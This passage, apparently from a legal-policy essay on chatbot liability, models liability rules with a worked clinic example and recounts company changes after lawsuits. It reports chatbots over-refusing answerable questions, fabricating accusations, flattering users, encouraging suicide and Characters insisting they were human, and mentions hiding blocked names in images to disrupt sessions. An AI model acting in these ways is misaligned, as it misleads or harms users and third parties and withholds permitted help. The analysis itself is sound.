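| Maintain a protocol for users who mention suicide | The company's process | Unsettled |
| Display a crisis line's number | A fixed factual message | Lenient test if the message is uncontroversial |
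| Never discuss suicide | A whole subject | Strict scrutiny |
| Never suggest that life is not worth living | One point of view | Very likely to fail |

California has chosen the middle of this range. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a law the governor signed in October 2025 requires chatbot operators to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors and to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service. The state therefore prescribes a short factual message and otherwise leaves the company to write its own replies.

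A company could object that the duty depends on content because it begins only when a conversation turns to one subject. A state could reply that the user's danger triggers the duty, and that the duty neither forbids nor requires an opinion. The state's reply seems better as long as regulators check only whether a protocol exists, whether the company has tested it and whether it ran. The reply would be weaker if regulators began faulting individual chatbot responses for not being hopeful enough, because they would then be judging words.

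The phrase "preventing suicidal content" is harder to defend because a strict reading would cover a chatbot that discusses *Hamlet* or helps a bereaved father write about his son. A narrower rule against encouraging suicide when a user has said he is in danger would protect the same people while restricting everyone else less.

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which xAI sued to block in July 2026, has also been criticized as too broad. A post by Masnick, collected in Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, condemns such apps, and Grok's pictures in particular, but argues that the law is so broad that it is pretty clearly unconstitutional. If xAI claims in its suit that generated pictures are its own expression, the women suing over Grok in California can quote that claim against it when it blames its users.

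## What each liability rule rewards, with a worked example

Every rule described so far also gives companies reasons to train and configure chatbots in particular ways. A developer that expects to pay damages for false accusations will test for them, and a clinic that expects to pay damages will rewrite its system prompt. Scholars developed the economics of accident law mostly for cars and factories, but it can also be used to compare how strong those reasons are.

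### Care, activity and the cheapest precaution

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys the standard theory, much of which he developed. The total cost of an accident risk is what people spend on preventing accidents plus the harm that happens anyway. If x is the spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident does, the expected total is x + p(x)h. The best level of care minimizes this total. It usually does not prevent every accident, because at some point another $1,000 of testing prevents less than $1,000 of harm.

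Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and the harm, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest overall. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at the level that is cheapest overall, the company will take exactly that much care, because extra care would cost money without benefiting it and less care would make it pay for the harm.

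In this simple model both rules lead companies to take the same care, but a judge applying strict liability needs to know only the harm, while a judge applying negligence must also work out what care was worthwhile and what the company did. If judges cannot observe a precaution, the negligence rule gives companies no reason to take it.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to show that the rules also differ in how much of a risky activity people choose to do. A careful driver who never pays for accidents will drive too many miles, because pedestrians bear part of the cost of each trip. For a chatbot, the level of activity includes whether the clinic runs one at all, how many questions it answers, and the range of subjects it covers.

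Lawyers often want to put liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Shavell notes that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Chatbots rarely fit that assumption, because the developer controls the training and the deployer controls the sources and the system prompt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that nobody in the supply chain fully understands how the system works.

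Competition for customers does little to protect Dr Osei. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, points out that users harmed by a bad AI system can switch to another, but third parties have no such leverage. Users' preferences may even work against her. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate accurate answers, hallucinations and, in most groups, refusals. Participants recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. A developer that trained its model on such ratings would teach it to guess. The questions were general knowledge, though, and a patient choosing a surgeon might feel differently.

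### The clinic in figures

All the figures in this example are invented. They illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that, without precautions, the clinic's assistant makes ten false statements a year about doctors like Dr Osei, each causing $20,000 of harm, for a total of $200,000 a year. For $30,000, the developer can train the model to indicate when it lacks information about a named person, which halves the harm. For $25,000, the clinic can connect the assistant to the public licensing register, test it with the names of local doctors and read a sample of its conversations, which cuts the harm by 60%. If both act, the developer's work reduces the harm to $100,000 and the clinic's cuts that by 60%, to $40,000.

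| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer only | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Deployer only | $25,000 | $80,000 | $105,000 |
| Both | $55,000 | $40,000 | $95,000 |

The clinic is the least-cost avoider because it prevents more harm than the developer while spending less. But the total cost of care and harm is lowest when the developer takes care too, since that costs $30,000 and prevents a further $40,000 of harm.

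The next table shows what the two companies would do under each rule if each company considered only its own costs, every target sued and courts awarded exactly the harm done. The companies make a deal with each other only in the last row.

| Rule | Who takes care | Total | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for both | Nobody | $200,000 | Targets |
| Strict liability on the developer alone | Developer | $130,000 | Developer |
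| Strict liability on the deployer alone | Deployer | $105,000 | Deployer |
| Strict liability, split equally | Deployer | $105,000 | Half each |
| Negligence, with care that courts can observe | Both | $95,000 | Targets |
| Deployer liability, with a cheap contract for developer care | Both | $95,000 | Deployer |

An equal split does not give the developer enough financial reason to take care. Once the clinic has taken care, $80,000 of harm remains, and the developer could cut that to $40,000 by spending $30,000. But the developer pays only half of the harm, so it would save only $20,000. No other fixed split would give both companies enough reason to take care, because the developer would have to bear more than 75% of the harm and the clinic more than about 42%, which together exceed 100%. Joint and several liability changes whom Dr Osei can collect from, but the companies still divide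 a single loss.

Negligence avoids this problem because a careless company faces the whole loss. If the clinic is careful and the developer is not, the developer pays $80,000, so it would rather spend $30,000 on care. Negligence therefore does best on cost, but once both companies are careful, neither is liable for the remaining $40,000, and two people like Dr Osei would go uncompensated each year.

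In the last row, the clinic pays the developer to do the extra training. The training is worth $40,000 to the clinic and costs the developer $30,000, so the deal leaves them $10,000 better off together. If negotiating and checking the work would cost more than $10,000, they won't make the deal, and the total goes back to $105,000. A clinic that accepts a large developer's standard terms is unlikely to get such a deal. A strictly liable developer would gain more by paying the clinic to take care, because $25,000 of clinic care would save it $60,000. It could also require precautions from all its customers at once through its usage policy. So where contracts are expensive, holding the developer liable might work better than the cheapest-avoider test implies.

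Under current law, American courts could not apply the strict liability rows to a libel claim, because the First Amendment requires some fault. Those rows more closely match German orders to stop, which do not depend on fault, and product claims over physical injury.

### How much depends on the figures

The developer's $30,000 matters most, because one round of training usually serves many customers. Suppose the training costs $3 million and works equally well for 1,000 similar clinics. That is $3,000 per clinic, so even half of a $40,000 saving is enough to persuade the developer. An equal split now leads both companies to take care, and the total falls to $68,000. But if only the clinics are liable, no single clinic will pay $3 million for training that also benefits the other 999, and each will hope the others pay.

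*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of this problem. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad advice about cancellations. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, and the firms bargain with it over fees, then invest in safety themselves and compete for customers. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firms money, so his model covers Dr Osei's losses only if the law or bad publicity makes somebody pay for them.

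The companies' precautions are also partly substitutes. In the clinic example, the clinic's care reduces the value of the developer's care from $100,000 to $40,000, so a rule that pushes one company to do more can lead the other to do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a general developer invests first and a specialist firm then adapts its technology, and a weak safety rule can lower investment in safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of competition between specialist firms. Neither result is a strong basis for legislation, since changing a few assumptions reverses it.

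The negligence row depends on what judges can see. If a judge can read the clinic's system prompt but cannot tell whether the developer's training was adequate, only the clinic will face a real standard, and the total returns to $105,000. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposes letting claimants reach a jury without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan worries that experts may be hard to find because so many have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If judges presumed carelessness whenever a company had kept no records, keeping logs would become part of taking care.

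*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law from this year under which developers and deployers share liability for certain discriminatory automated decisions according to their relative fault. A company that has taken proper care can therefore expect a share near zero, which it could not under a fixed split. The law would work much like the negligence row if juries set percentages according to each company's care, but they may not. The same paper cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries were less likely to put more than 50% of the fault on victims in states where doing so would have left the victims with nothing.

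### Too much activity, or too few answers

Suppose the assistant is worth $70,000 a year to the two companies together, before any spending on care. Even if both take care, precautions cost $55,000 and the remaining harm comes to $40,000, for a total of $25,000 more than the assistant is worth. Under negligence, the companies pay only for the precautions, so they keep it running. If they also had to pay for the harm, they would switch it off.

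Now suppose patients also get $50,000 of benefit that neither company can charge for. The assistant is then worth $120,000 and should stay on, but companies that had to pay the full $95,000 would still switch it off. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, since general-purpose models produce many benefits that their developers do not collect.

Shavell and Weil both answer this objection by proposing subsidies for such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer with a large grant would still want to suppress any answer that might get it sued. The reply is convincing, because a subsidy would change what the model says only if it rewarded specific useful answers, and no agency could administer that.

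Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to ask only narrow questions about care. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. With AI, he expects them to ask whether the company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have released the system. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could treat the release itself as negligent. *Walters* supports Weil's prediction, since the judge refused to find it negligent to release a chatbot known to make errors.

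Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would combine the two approaches. A developer would be liable if its AI did something that would be a tort (a civil wrong) for a human, unless the user or an intermediary that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. In the clinic example, a similar rule would make a careless clinic pay, and the developer would pay for any harm a careful clinic could not prevent. The developer would then pay $80,000 for harm if it took no care, or $70,000 for care and the remaining harm if it did, so it would take care. The total would be $95,000, as under negligence, but Dr Osei would be compensated. However, the developer would save only $10,000 by taking care, and the constitutional fault requirement would still limit the rule in libel cases.

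A company can also reduce its liability by making the chatbot answer less. Suppose the clinic adds a line to the system prompt forbidding all discussion of other doctors. The ban costs $1,000 and prevents all ten false statements, but patients lose some useful answers. If those answers were worth less than $94,000 a year, the ban is better than the best result in the first table. That is very likely true for a clinic, whose patients can look up a doctor on the licensing register. For a search engine, whose users want to find out about other people, the lost answers could be worth far more than the harm. A strictly liable search company would still have the same reason as the clinic to impose the ban, because its users would bear most of the loss.

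Henderson and colleagues warn that broad liability could produce systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing about them. They mention a California school district that was held liable for recommending a former employee while concealing accusations of sexual misconduct. A chatbot that praised everyone could cause similar harm.

Over-refusal can occur without a lawsuit. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 in which the largest version had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or unfairly applied. Even when the help involved no dangerous knowledge, models refused 59.6% of the time. Neither study tested the effect of liability, but they suggest that a developer under legal pressure could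 reduce its exposure by encouraging its models' existing tendency to refuse.

### Reasons not to look

A rule that makes a developer liable only for what it knows discourages it from looking for problems. Suppose the developer could spend $2,000 to test whether its model invents disciplinary records. If the test finds the problem, the developer must either fix it or risk a finding that it acted recklessly. If it never runs the test, it can say it didn't know. Henderson and colleagues criticize the actual malice rule on this ground. They add that training with human feedback carries the same risk, because training a model to avoid particular falsehoods creates evidence that the developer expected them.

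The same problem arises outside actual malice. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer with warning signs in its own records is more blameworthy than one that failed to gather any. That is a sensible view of blame, but on its own it makes gathering warning signs riskier. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive the most disturbing side effect of AI liability, because society depends on developers to discover what their systems can do. He suggests extra damages for a company that failed to investigate or disclose harm it had wrongly caused, which would make it more expensive to stay ignorant than to investigate.

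Notice-and-blocking has a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose two of the ten false statements repeat something a target has already reported, and the company is liable only for those two, or $40,000. The clinic's full package of care would cost $25,000 and reduce that liability by $24,000, so it isn't worthwhile, but a $5,000 block list that stops both repeats is. The total is then $165,000, including $160,000 in harm from the eight statements that nobody has prevented. The company also gains whenever a target gives up looking for the complaint form.

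Strict liability gives almost the same result if only two in ten targets learn what the chatbot said about them. The clinic again expects to pay $40,000 and has no reason to take care. One remedy is to award each successful claimant five times the harm, so that the company pays for about as much harm as it caused. Juries sometimes award punitive damages, but in American libel cases these often require actual malice, which again raises the question of what the company knew.

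Disclaimers also let a developer avoid paying for accuracy. If a court accepts "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as a sufficient answer, the developer can add that sentence instead of spending $30,000 on training. The harm stays at $200,000 unless the disclaimer makes readers more sceptical. Contract terms can go further. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, criticises providers for assigning all responsibility for outputs to users when the providers alone determine the model. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that courts threw out comparable disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still let them stand for software. Such terms do not bind Dr Osei, but they still weaken the pressure on the company, because the people most likely to notice errors have signed away their claims.

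### Defendants who cannot pay

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will ignore the part it cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

Suppose the clinic has only $40,000 to lose and is strictly liable for all the harm, which for simplicity is certain. Without care, it owes $200,000 and loses everything. With care, it spends $25,000, still owes $80,000, and loses the remaining $15,000. It therefore gains nothing by taking care, and neither does any clinic with less than $105,000. Under negligence, the clinic could spend $25,000 on care, escape liability and keep the other $15,000. Negligence in this example gives clinics with as little as about $25,000 a reason to take care, which matches Shavell's general finding that it works better than strict liability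 against poor defendants. Victims are no better compensated, however, since a clinic that has taken care owes them nothing.

Insurance can help, but a poor defendant has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the person would never otherwise bear. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums then bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) warns that such requirements can shut out small firms whose work is worthwhile, and that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers cannot observe how careful the insured firm is. An insurer could easily check whether the clinic's assistant searches the licensing register, but not how attentively an employee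 reads the logs. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic case of the problem of defendants who cannot pay in full, because start-ups with limited funds provide many of them.

The large developers can afford to pay Dr Osei, but not the victims of a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes, but his figures support this only in part. A strictly liable developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it would choose the basic programme, which costs it about $60 million including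 the expected loss, against $75 million for the advanced one. If a court required the advanced programme, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If a court required the comprehensive programme, a purely self-interested developer would not comply, because it would be spending $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. Yet the comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that governments must regulate the largest developers in advance.

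In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, because nobody could collect compensation after a true catastrophe. A company would then pay early for the larger risk it took. He would also impose strict liability and require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's notice of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

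In an online discussion, Weil acknowledged that companies might focus on eliminating the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. Most libel cases would probably fail that test, because a filter that removes accusations against named people doesn't make a model safer in other ways, although training the model not to present guesses as fact might.

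Chatbots also do widespread harm that is too small per person for anyone to sue over. If wrong answers cost 10,000 users $20 each, the total harm is $200,000, the same as in the clinic example, but no user will hire a lawyer over $20. A developer that spends its safety budget according to its legal bills will work on preventing harm to named people and suicidal users, and much less on slightly wrong answers about voting deadlines or medicines. Class actions and suits by public authorities can partly fill this gap.

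### The engineering work each rule encourages

Developers and deployers can make false answers rarer in several ways. Truthfulness training teaches a model to claim only what it has good reason to believe. One method, R-Tuning, trains it to answer the questions it is confident about and decline the others. Nahar and colleagues note that common accuracy tests work against this, because a model scores better by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. Grounding, scope limits, logging and correction channels mostly come at deployment.

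| Rule | Work it encourages | Work it neglects or discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for copied text | Quoting sources word for word | Training the model to correct or soften what it finds |
| Liability that begins with knowledge | Block lists for reported falsehoods | Testing, and complaint forms that are easy to find |
| Strict liability on the developer | Truthfulness training, refusals, strict usage policies | Grounding and scope limits by the deployer |
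| Strict liability on the deployer | Grounding, scope limits, careful choice of model | Truthfulness training, unless customers pay for it |
| Negligence | Documented tests, logs, safeguards that other companies use | Precautions that leave no record |

The first row follows from Section 230, which protects copied text better than rewritten text. Henderson and colleagues point out that copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because a system that closely reproduces one source has a weaker claim to fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. A developer responding to both incentives might quote only text that is out of copyright or that it has licensed.

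Even a well-chosen standard of care can push companies towards the wrong products. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that large developers may avoid building specialised systems if those systems must meet a higher standard. Users would then ask a general chatbot their medical questions, and it might lack both a doctor's supervision and checked sources. A court could prevent this by basing the standard on the questions a system answers, whatever its maker calls the system.

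Henderson and colleagues would make a company liable for AI-generated libel only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false speech, regardless of its state of mind. The list of agreed practices that earn this safe harbour could include grounding for factual searches, limits on sensitive subjects and a way to correct persistent errors. Companies would no longer benefit from ignorance, and they would know in advance what they had to do. But they would have little reason to do more than the list requires, and an old list could protect companies that had stopped improving. Whoever writes the list would have to revise it often, and the developers, who know most about what is feasible, would have an interest in keeping it short.

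## What companies have changed after complaints and lawsuits

Companies rarely explain why they have changed a chatbot, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from the timing. This inference is fairly safe when a company changes exactly what somebody complained about within a few weeks of the complaint. It is weaker when claimants, regulators and journalists were all asking for the same change, as they were with how chatbots treat teenagers.

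| When | Trigger | Change | Evidence that legal pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI | ChatGPT stopped writing his name | Strong on timing, though OpenAI has not confirmed it |
| 2025 | A consumer association's demand | Aesthetify switched off its chatbot, then filtered out "Facharzt" | Very strong; the judgment records it |
| August 2025 | Starbuck's suit against Meta | Meta took him on as an adviser | Certain, because it was part of the settlement |
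| September 2025 | The Raines' suit | OpenAI added parental controls | Strong; it announced them within a week |
| Early November 2025 | A US senator's letter | Google removed Gemma from AI Studio | Strong, but the pressure was political |
| November 2025 | Suits, regulators and a Senate bill | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors | Strong, but the suits were only one of several pressures |
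| Early 2026 | The Munich publishers' complaint | Google's AI Overview began warning against the mix-up | Moderate; Google credits machine learning |

Most of the changes in the table do not make similar errors less likely for people who have never complained, because only a change to the model or its sources does that.

### Blocking a name

ChatGPT falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. About a month after he threatened to sue, a reader noticed that ChatGPT broke down when it reached his name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Hood apparently dropped the matter in February 2024 (Binns and Edwards, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, 2024), but ChatGPT still could not write his name that December.

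Few people knew about ChatGPT's name filter until the end of November 2024, when users found that the chatbot also could not write "David Mayer". They soon found that it failed on Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza too. 404 Media reported that when a user typed a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied only that it could not respond.

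The names seem to have been added to the list for different reasons. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment, but he told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had neither complained nor asked for a block, and nobody could explain why Faber was on the list. According to Deccan Herald, OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", the name that made the filter famous, for privacy protection. If that is right, the Mayer case is poor evidence of legal pressure, and the evidence comes mainly from Hood and, to a lesser extent, from Turley and Scorza.

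The filter caused problems for other people with the same names. When OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", ChatGPT told Entrepreneur that the name was relatively common and asked which one the user meant. While the block lasted, a school secretary could not have used ChatGPT on a class list that included a David Mayer. TechRound mentions similar everyday problems and reports that researchers hid blocked names in images, in barely legible text. A stranger could use that trick to interrupt someone else's session. The filter also disadvantaged the people it was supposed to protect, since a student could not ask ChatGPT about Turley's published work.

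Under Volokh's narrower notice-and-blocking proposal, ChatGPT could still have described Hood as a mayor or a whistleblower, but somebody would have had to find out what was true. Blocking his whole name requires no investigation. Techdirt calls blocking names possibly the least costly way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but doubts that it can last.

Binns and Edwards point out that a name filter does not change the model and may fail. If a user described Hood by his office instead of his name, the model might still have said that he took part in the bribery. The filter hid the error from people who typed his name, but it did not protect other whistleblowers whom the model might confuse with the culprits.

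### Correcting one answer

Google made a more precise change in the Munich case. The publishers' complaint did not stop the accusations at first. According to paragraph 5 of LG München I, later searches for the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam) brought up different overviews, including one with an express warning not to confuse the publishers' business with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

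That is close to what the publishers needed. Someone who searches for the shop and "scam" has probably already heard a rumour. The new text corrects it, whereas a name filter would return a blank result and leave the rumour uncorrected.

It is less clear that the complaint caused the correction. Google told the court that a revision "through machine learning" had removed the old text, and argued that this met its duty to check. It therefore linked the change to the complaint to support its defence, but did not say that anyone had decided to fix the answer. The publishers' dispute may also have put new pages on the web for the system to find. The new wording fits the complaint so closely that coincidence seems unlikely, but the judgment does not settle the question.

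Google did not sign an undertaking, which adds to the doubt about whether it repaired the underlying fault. It may have had other reasons for not signing, but signing would have been less risky if it had repaired that fault.

The corrected overview now calls another company dubious, and by the judges' reasoning, that is Google's statement. If that company sued, Google would have to show that the facts behind the description were true. The law firm's warning, which the software originally misread, might help because it does seem to concern that company.

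In October 2025, after Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said that most of his allegations concerned errors by Bard that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The 22 outputs in his claim date from August to October 2025. If those dates are right, Google had at most fixed particular answers, and its newer systems were still falsely accusing him of crimes.

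### Restricting who may use the model

At a Senate hearing in autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative about news articles fabricated by Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, that linked her and Starbuck to child abuse allegations. She then found that Gemma also produced links to fake articles when asked whether she had been accused of rape. By 3 November Google had withdrawn Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use it through their own software.

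Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied. In her second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), she pointed out that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads, not people. Google could not recall those copies by closing its own website.

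Google's distinction between developers and the public makes some sense, because a developer can ground the model in reliable documents before anyone else sees its answers. But the distinction protects people only if developers do this. If the clinic's supplier had built the assistant on Gemma, the withdrawal would not have affected Dr Osei.

Blackburn's best argument was that Gemini, Google's flagship, did not invent an accusation when she asked it the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the safeguards. One question is weak evidence because a chatbot's answers vary so much. A small model that people can run on their own computers also holds fewer facts than a flagship. That doesn't mean a small model must guess, however, and a Gemma trained to say when it had no information would have been the fairer comparison.

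Age restrictions have followed complaints about how chatbots treat minors. Within a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024, Character Technologies announced a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line, and changes to what minors would see. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its Characters for people under 18 by 25 November, and limit those conversations to two hours a day until then.

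When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban minors from open-ended chats, several families had sued it and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Senators had introduced a bill the day before to keep such chatbots away from minors. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions as its reasons. Pressure from lawsuits, regulators and legislators together almost certainly caused the ban, but nobody can say how much of it was due to the lawsuits.

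OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raine family sued it, and launched them on 29 September. The company said the work was already under way, which may be true, but the suit surely affected the timing. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

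Both measures address faults claimants had named, and both probably prevent some harm. Character.AI's ban would have kept Sewell Setzer out of the conversations his mother blames, if the app had recognised his age. OpenAI's controls depend on parents knowing enough to use them, and the Raines only learned what Adam had been discussing after he died. Neither measure changes what chatbots tell adults such as Shamblin, Hill or Works.

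### Changing the model

The clearest change to a model itself came on 27 October 2025, when OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain ChatGPT's default model. It said that answers falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. The retraining affects every user of the model, including adults.

The update came two months after the Raines sued, so the suit may have hastened it. But in April 2025, before any family had sued the company over a death, OpenAI had already withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because users found it too flattering. Developers have commercial reasons to fix some faults, such as a chatbot's manner towards its users, because customers notice them. Customers have no similar way of noticing when a chatbot falsely accuses a stranger.

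Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck promised a change to the model but did not describe it. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reports that Starbuck sued in April 2025 because Meta AI repeatedly claimed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. That month Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to him on X and admitted that an earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Under the August settlement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team on political bias and hallucinations. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* quotes their joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since engaging with him.

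The statement gives no error rates, and both parties had reasons to sound pleased. It also combines political bias with factual error, which needs a different remedy. A politically even-handed model can still invent a conviction for a private person, and a false claim about a riot is a factual error whatever the target's politics. Dr Osei benefits if Meta has reduced hallucinations generally, but not if it has mainly checked answers about prominent conservatives. A claimant with a large following can bargain for a role inside the company, a remedy most targets could not expect.

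### Changing only the warning

The notice Riehl saw under ChatGPT's text box in 2023 warned of errors about people, among other things. OpenAI later shortened it to a statement that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. The new notice doesn't mention people, although Hood, Turley and Walters had all complained by mid-2023 about ChatGPT's statements about them. No public evidence shows that these complaints influenced the wording, and more people may read a shorter notice.

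American companies have good reason to keep such notices after *Walters*, and Google is relying on them to defend against Starbuck's lawsuit, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*.

Character Technologies revised its notice too, in October 2024, to remind users in every chat that they were not talking to a real person. This is more useful than a general warning about accuracy because it addresses a specific false belief. But Garcia alleged that the Characters insisted they were human. If the notice contradicts the conversation, a lonely teenager has to decide which to believe. Training the Characters never to claim to be human would remove the contradiction.

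### What insurers have stopped covering

Insurers have responded by changing their policies. For years, ordinary business liability insurance covered losses from AI because nothing in the policy excluded them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording most American insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

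*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms of AI exclusion. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage caused by a business's products or completed work. Under either of the first two, the clinic would have to pay Dr Osei itself, and the developer's usual indemnity would not help because it covers only intellectual property claims.

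Lyons attributes the exclusions mainly to uncertainty. One faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have little history to use in setting prices. Libel suits are at most a small part of that worry, so the exclusions are weak evidence of what those suits have achieved.

It is uncertain how many businesses have lost insurance cover for AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view of Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, that many have lost it without buying a replacement. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank's report in September, which found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, helps to reconcile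 these accounts. Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings for generative AI exclusions between January and late April. Regulators had approved about 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. However, an insurer that files a form need not use it, and may keep it for customers who look risky.

The wording will probably cause further disputes. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopted broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The standard form excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI. That plainly covers the assistant's sentence about Dr Osei, but it is less clear whether it covers a receptionist who reads the sentence on her screen and repeats it to a patient by phone.

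An insurance exclusion moves the cost of a chatbot's errors from the insurer to the clinic, and then to Dr Osei once the clinic's money runs out, without making the chatbot more accurate. A clinic with assets to protect may limit what its assistant discusses in response. Big "I" reports a prediction that insurers will start offering a second kind of exclusion that restores cover for AI use the customer has disclosed and can audit. To qualify, the clinic would have to keep its prompts and logs, which Dr Osei's lawyer would ask for.
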